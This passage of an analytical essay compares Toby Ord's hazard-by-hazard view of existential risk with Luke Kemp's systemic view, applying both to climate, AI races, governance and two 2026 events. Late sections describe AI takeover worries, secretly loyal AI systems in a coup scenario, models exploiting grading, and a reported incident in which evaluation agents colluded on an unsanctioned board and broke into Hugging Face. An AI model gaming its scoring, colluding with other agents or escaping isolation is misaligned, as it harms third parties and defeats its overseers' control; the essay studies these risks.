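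He also allowed for *risk factors*, which make several existential catastrophes more likely without necessarily causing one directly. His main example is war between great powers, which could lead to nuclear strikes, new biological weapons and less cooperation on other problems. Ord guessed in the book that about a tenth of existential risk would disappear if people knew no such war would happen this century. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, many times his figure for climate change or for nuclear war alone.

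### Studying the system that a hazard strikes

The systemic approach treats a hazard as one of four things that risk depends on. The others are *vulnerability*, the features of a society that determine how much damage the hazard does; *exposure*, the people and things in its path; and *response*, what people do about it, which can make matters worse.

Kemp illustrates the difference with Caracol, a Maya city-state that went through two similar droughts. It came through one with few signs of breakdown, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. By the time of the crisis, war and inequality had divided the city, and this apparently mattered more than the severity of the drought. A single city isn't enough to establish a general rule, but the comparison is useful because the hazard stayed roughly the same while the society changed.

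Responses to a hazard can create risks of their own. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, decades' worth of warming could arrive within years. Kemp and his co-authors call such a danger a *latent risk*, because it stays dormant until something else goes wrong.

Arnscheidt and colleagues also stress *amplification*, in which a connected world turns a small event into a large one. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. They think the world has become more vulnerable because it is more closely connected, depends more on technology that no individual fully understands, and has less variety to fall back on. Food production relies heavily on a few staple grains, companies and countries.

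### Kemp's case against the list

Kemp's criticism of the older approach became widely known through *Democratising Risk* (2021), written with Carla Zoe Cremer. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had shaped the study of existential risk around a "techno-utopian approach". This approach places great value on a vast, technologically advanced future population and regards losing that future as the worst possible outcome. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the moral question of how bad that would be. They also wanted the public to have more say over which risks to run.

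Kemp later applied this objection to Ord's definition. Ord thinks people should first make humanity safe and then take a long time to work out what its potential is. Kemp objects that nobody can measure threats to a potential that people will define only after they have removed those threats. The objection has little force for extinction, which would end every kind of human potential, but it matters more for outcomes that people value differently. Under an older definition, a world that chose to limit economic growth and never spread into space might count as an existential catastrophe, although many people might be happy to live in it.

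In *Climate endgame* (2022), published in PNAS, Kemp and ten co-authors set out a research programme on whether climate change could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill very large numbers of people, how vulnerable societies are to knock-on effects such as war and financial crisis, and how to assess all this together with other global dangers. One motive was the lack of research on high warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations' climate science body, and more than 60% of its authors who responded to a survey expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100. Yet fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in the panel's reports concerned warming that high.

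Kemp and Ord draw different conclusions from much the same climate science. The IPCC has narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and the highest emissions scenario now looks less likely. Ord concludes that existential risk has fallen, because he thinks most of it came from extreme warming. Kemp accepts both findings but is less reassured, because he thinks even 2°C could be catastrophic under the wrong social conditions.

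In his 2023 chapter, Kemp goes further and calls the question "Is climate change an existential threat?" misleading. He imagines a world that has warmed by 4°C by 2075. A hurricane hits New York, and NATO starts spraying particles to cool the planet. International tension grows into a nuclear war, which stops the spraying, and temperatures soar. A modified smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory. The survivors cannot rebuild the technology they need, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand. Kemp argues that a more equal and cooperative society might have survived the same environmental conditions, and concludes that "no single hazard is an existential risk".

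That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since a large enough asteroid could kill everyone however equal they were. The question about climate change is also still reasonable, because even though every disaster has several causes, people can ask how much each adds. For example, they could ask how far the chance of extinction would fall if warming stopped at 2°C, which fits Kemp's own proposal to treat hazards as contributors to an overall risk. His story is also much less likely than its vivid detail makes it seem. If it needs seven separate steps and each has an even chance of following the last, the chance of the whole sequence is below 1%. But many other sequences could end the same way, and a list of separate hazards would tend to miss them.

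Kemp also calls Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change largely baseless, because even the best forecasters have little accuracy beyond a year. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure. But anyone dividing a budget must judge which dangers are larger, and a rough number lets others see and dispute that judgement.

### When lowering vulnerability works better

An illustrative calculation shows when each approach is more useful. Suppose three independent hazards each have a 5% chance of striking this century, and each strike has a 40% chance of becoming a global catastrophe. Each hazard then carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. Removing one hazard lowers this to about 4%. Halving vulnerability, so that a strike has only a 20% chance of becoming a catastrophe, lowers it to about 3%.

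Now suppose the first hazard has a 10% chance of striking and, if it strikes, a 90% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and that nothing about society changes these odds. The other two hazards stay as they were.

| Illustrative risk of catastrophe | Three equal hazards | One dominant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Remove one hazard (the dominant one, if any) | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Halve vulnerability where possible | 3.0% | 10.8% |

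Cutting vulnerability by a third does about as much good as removing one of three equal hazards, and if there are ten, a cut of a tenth is enough. The systemic approach therefore helps most when many hazards matter and the same social weaknesses worsen them all. Ord's estimates look more like the right-hand column, because misaligned AI accounts for about 10 of his 17 percentage points. That comparison holds only if social resilience would do little against misaligned AI.

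The calculation leaves out cost, and halving the vulnerability of the whole world may be much harder than removing a single hazard. It also assumes that the hazards are independent. In Kemp's Dunedin story, the nuclear war sets off several of the later disasters, so preventing it would reduce the total risk by more than the war's own share. Studying the whole system can therefore strengthen the case for concentrating on one hazard.

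### Which approach is easier to act on?

Studying one hazard at a time tends to produce specific remedies. For pandemics, Ord recommends sequencing the genetic material in wastewater to detect new viruses early, and cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. The approach also makes it easier to see when a hazard is being neglected. The MacArthur Foundation had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and Ord pointed out that it withdrew just as nuclear risk was rising. Researchers can also test parts of an existential risk estimate, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, although they can't test the whole estimate directly.

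Systemic accounts are harder to test. After the fact, one can attribute a society's survival to a small shock, or its collapse to its vulnerability. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure vulnerability before the shock. Arnscheidt and colleagues provide no such measure. They say their framework is not a complete causal model and that nobody can know the full state of the global system. Their advice to make governance more flexible and adaptive is also difficult to turn into a budget.

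Supporters have two good replies. First, some systemic remedies are concrete, such as backups for critical infrastructure and a wider range of food sources. Kemp adds that responsibility is concentrated, with ten countries accounting for more than 75% of historical emissions, so limiting the power of a few governments and companies could reduce several hazards at once. Second, researchers can test claims about vulnerability by comparing how different societies cope with similar shocks, as Peregrine did for late antiquity.

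The two approaches are compatible in principle. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war combines the chance of a war with the chance that humanity never recovers from it, and the second depends on vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe their framework as complementing others. Some organisations use both approaches. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has separate chapters on individual risks and a concluding chapter on "a system under stress".

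The two approaches conflict when money or attention is limited. A hazard-first researcher can rank a social condition alongside hazards by estimating how much risk would disappear without it, as Ord does for great-power war. Kemp has offered no comparable estimate for inequality. He would need one to show that reducing inequality should come before, for example, better detection of new viruses.

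## What the theory says about artificial intelligence

Whether researchers rank hazards or study vulnerability greatly affects how they see AI. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, is by far the largest risk in Ord's ranking. Kemp treats AI as less special. He thinks a few powerful organisations are building it for the same reasons that others built nuclear arsenals, and that it gives rulers new versions of the tools Goliaths have always used.

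### The "agents of doom"

Kemp used the phrase "agents of doom" in a 2021 essay for BBC Future to describe large organisations that contribute directly to catastrophic risk and profit from it, such as arms makers, fossil-fuel companies and big technology firms. According to CSER's notice of the essay, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to one source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

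He repeated the argument on the Mongabay podcast in 2025. The United States and Russia hold about 85% of the world's nuclear weapons, and he said only three companies were developing AI at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (He said all three were based in the United States, but Google DeepMind's headquarters is in London.) Kemp also considers these companies' practices extractive. He said they train models on other people's data without paying for it, rely on moderators in Kenya who earn one to three dollars an hour, and need cobalt that children often mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

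A few organisations clearly create these hazards, but their small number isn't necessarily what makes them dangerous. If three laboratories each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 6%, and with ten it would be about 18%. Governments can also inspect three companies more easily than thirty. Kemp's point is a good reason to put these organisations under outside control, as he wants, but not a reason to spread the technology more widely.

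### Why the companies race

Kemp blames what he calls "Goliath traps", in which everyone pursues their own interest and ends up worse off. He argued on The Great Simplification that ordinary people mostly avoid such traps. In experiments with a shared resource, for example, participants who can talk to each other tend not to exhaust it. Corporations and states are more likely to fall into these traps, because they promote people who crave status and reward them for winning. He asked listeners to picture ExxonMobil or Russia as a person who boasts constantly, distrusts the neighbours and stockpiles weapons. He also thinks rivals sometimes cooperate. Oil companies, for example, compete for customers but lobby together against climate policy.

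Races also produce new hazards. In 1950, Kemp says, a researcher on existential risk would have worried only about nuclear weapons, whereas his colleagues now study AI, engineered pandemics and climate change as well. He expects a race that lasts for centuries to end in nuclear war or something worse. A constant yearly risk would make this likely. At 0.5% a year, the chance of such a catastrophe reaches 39% after one century and 78% after three. But if the yearly risk started at 0.5% and shrank by a fiftieth every year, the total chance would never exceed about 22%, however long the race went on.

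### Data, drones and surveillance

Kemp sees a digital version of each of the three conditions that produced the first Goliaths. Data are a new lootable resource. Autonomous weapons are monopolisable because one person or a small group could command them. Surveillance cages people as deserts and rivers once did, because they cannot escape a state that can find them anywhere. The first kings of Egypt knew almost nothing about individual subjects, but a modern state or the head of Google may know a person's income, searches and politics.

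Kemp calls the possible result the *Silicon Goliath*. Its rulers would extract data, use them to train AI systems that predict and control people, and enforce their rules with weapons that only a small elite commands.

The comparison works best for weapons. Past rulers needed soldiers, who could join a revolt or refuse to fire. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI might remove that check. A chief executive could replace employees with obedient AI systems and order those systems to make future ones secretly loyal. The future systems could then develop military AI with the same loyalty, which the armed forces would go on to use. Data fit the theory less well. A tax collector who takes grain leaves the farmer with less to eat, but a company that copies someone's browsing history doesn't deprive them of it. Data help rulers watch people, but they aren't a store of wealth as grain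 was.

If extraction makes Goliaths fragile, as Kemp argues in his history, a Silicon Goliath should become fragile too, so he needs to explain why AI would let it last.

### How likely Kemp thinks each future is

Kemp sees three possible futures: "self-termination", meaning a global collapse that humans bring on themselves; the Silicon Goliath; and a democratic world that has dismantled its dominance hierarchies. According to Wismayer, he considers self-termination the most likely. On The Great Simplification, he called the democratic future the "least likely" but the one most worth fighting for, without giving percentages. He also said that societies were heading towards a Silicon Goliath in the short term, even if they eventually collapsed, and that mass-surveillance states were "close to the default condition".

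Self-termination includes nuclear war and ecological breakdown, so this ranking does not show how likely he thinks extinction from AI alone is. When he discusses extinction from AI, he mostly criticises developers by citing their own fears. He says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction at 25% and builds the technology anyway. (Amodei's estimate was for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.) Kemp adds that most people in large surveys do not want companies to build AI as capable as humans. His own concern extends beyond superintelligence. According to the notes to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, an interview with him, AI can be dangerous without resembling Skynet, the hostile machine of the *Terminator* films, because it speeds up arms races, surveillance and decisions in a crisis.

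### Juries, payment for harm and a wealth cap

Kemp's main remedy is to let randomly chosen citizens decide about dangerous technology. Near the end of *Goliath's Curse* he imagines a "Trinity jury" that decides whether to carry out the 1945 Trinity test in New Mexico, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. The jurors learn that Germany is no longer building a bomb, and that physicists have considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Kemp told Wismayer that 100 Americans chosen by lottery would almost certainly have said no.

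That is too confident. By 1945 the project's physicists had calculated that ignition was practically impossible, and the war with Japan was still going on. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. They answered after the bombings and without deliberating, so a jury might have decided differently. But its verdict would have depended heavily on how experts described a tiny risk.

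Kemp would place juries, chosen by lottery, beside company boards and require both to approve risky decisions. A lottery does not favour people who crave status, and jurors serve too briefly for power to corrupt them. He cites Ireland, where a citizens' assembly helped to settle the debate over abortion. However, a jury at one company cannot stop its rivals, and the jurors would depend on information that the company largely controls.

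Kemp also wants companies and states to pay for the damage they cause. This would work poorly for the worst risks, because no company can pay more than it owns and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the firm's expected loss is at most $5 billion.

Third, he proposes limiting personal wealth to $10 million, so that billionaires cannot buy political influence or control of the media. He thinks a group of countries, including at least one powerful one, would have to adopt the limit first and then penalise tax havens that refused to follow. The limit might not slow AI, because companies and governments could still pool enough money to build it. The Soviet Union built a vast nuclear arsenal without any billionaires. Kemp would also attack each kind of Goliath fuel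 directly, through limits on surveillance, more open borders, greater scrutiny of the military and unions that bargain over the sale of people's data.

### Should one institution govern AI?

Most of these measures would need international cooperation. In 2019 Kemp co-wrote a proposal for specialised, centralised agencies to coordinate AI policy between governments. He was more cautious a year later in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which used the history of trade and environmental treaties to compare a single global body with several smaller ones.

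A single body can be powerful. The World Trade Organization has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. In a patchwork of separate agreements, one can also undermine the goals of another. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, but it encouraged countries to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases.

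Central institutions are slow to build. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. Strict rules may also drive away the countries that matter most. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join. Kemp's wealth cap would face the same difficulty.

Cihon and colleagues worry most that a central body would be brittle. Lobbyists would have only one target to capture, and the features that keep the body stable may stop it from adapting, so that it could "break before it bends". If it fails, everything it covers fails with it, whereas a patchwork of institutions fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. But powerful states and companies can also capture a patchwork, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a bad central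 body could be worse than none. They recommend watching whether existing institutions fill the gaps, and suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation to keep any central body flexible.

### Would misaligned AI be safe in democratic hands?

Kemp's remedies would change who controls AI, but they would not by themselves make AI do what its controllers want. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argued in a Carnegie Endowment interview that increasingly powerful AI has put humanity on a path to extinction, which it will stay on unless countries act together. As the book's title implies, he thinks such AI would be unsafe even if its builders meant well.

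Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (quoted in *"Sock puppets"*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. A citizens' jury could ban such training but could not tell developers what to use instead.

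Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competition may have different causes and require different safeguards. Harmful use, for instance, may begin with a system that works as its makers intended. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also treats AI takeover and the seizure of power by people who control AI as separate problems, though it notes in *Extreme power concentration* that some of the same dynamics could lead to both.

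Kemp's defenders can reply that competition determines how much care companies take. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the complaint that companies neglect potentially effective security measures because these would slow them down against competitors.

In a hypothetical example that tests how far this reply holds, two equally capable firms are racing to build a powerful AI system. Each values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. The winner's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the firm rushed and a 5% chance if it took care. A firm that rushes against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. If both rush or both take care, each has an even chance of winning.

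| Illustrative value to a firm | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The firm takes care | 57 | 33 |
| The firm rushes | 76 | 54 |

Rushing is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 54, although both would get 57 by taking care. If the value of losing rises from 20 to 90, each firm does best by taking care, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. This supports Kemp's idea that sharing gains more equally would make races less dangerous. But ending the race only lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. To lower it further, the firms would need better technical methods or would have to stop building the system.

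### Losing control gradually

AI could also cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts an abrupt, *decisive* catastrophe with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses weaken society until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse. This closely resembles Kemp's account of how extraction weakened empires until a drought or invasion brought them down. The main difference is that Kasirzadeh starts from the harms AI causes, while Kemp starts from inequality that existed long before AI. Kasirzadeh does not say how much accumulated harm would be critical, so the hypothesis is hard to test before a collapse.

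*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a collapse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

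This helps explain how a Silicon Goliath could last. Earlier rulers had to worry that their subjects would leave, rebel or stop working, but a ruler with automated farms, factories and armies would not need them. It also suggests that the elite could lose control along with everyone else, a possibility Kemp's theory tends to overlook. However, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people if they can still take those decisions back.

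### Two events of 2026

Two events in 2026 are a rough test of these views. Kemp made his argument before either event, so applying it to them goes beyond what he said in those interviews.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

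That motive fits the misalignment view well, because it is close to the behaviour Christiano fears. A publicly owned laboratory that trained its agents the same way might have had the same problem. But effective isolation would have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California is right, the agents attacked because of misalignment, and poor safeguards let them succeed. Kemp's theory would gain specific support only from evidence that competition had weakened the safeguards, such as records of managers skipping checks to save time.

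The other event was a run of technology outages between 11 and 17 November, which the Associated Press (November 2026) described in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*. They hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were rushing to patch software flaws that AI had found, and patches can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

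Five failures in a week could be a coincidence, and nobody can infer much from the cluster without knowing the usual rate. If unrelated outages of this size happened once a week on average, a week with at least five would occur about once every five years. If they happened once a fortnight on average, such a week would occur about once a century.

The NSA's outage is more informative. Neither misalignment nor inequality explains it, since no AI system disobeyed anyone and the agency was trying to protect itself. It looks more like one of Kasirzadeh's small disruptions, and the harm came from the response to a hazard. But the patches also closed holes that attackers could have used, so they may have left the agency safer overall. An accumulative catastrophe would require such disruptions to build up faster than people could repair the damage, and one week of outages is far too short to show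 whether that is happening.
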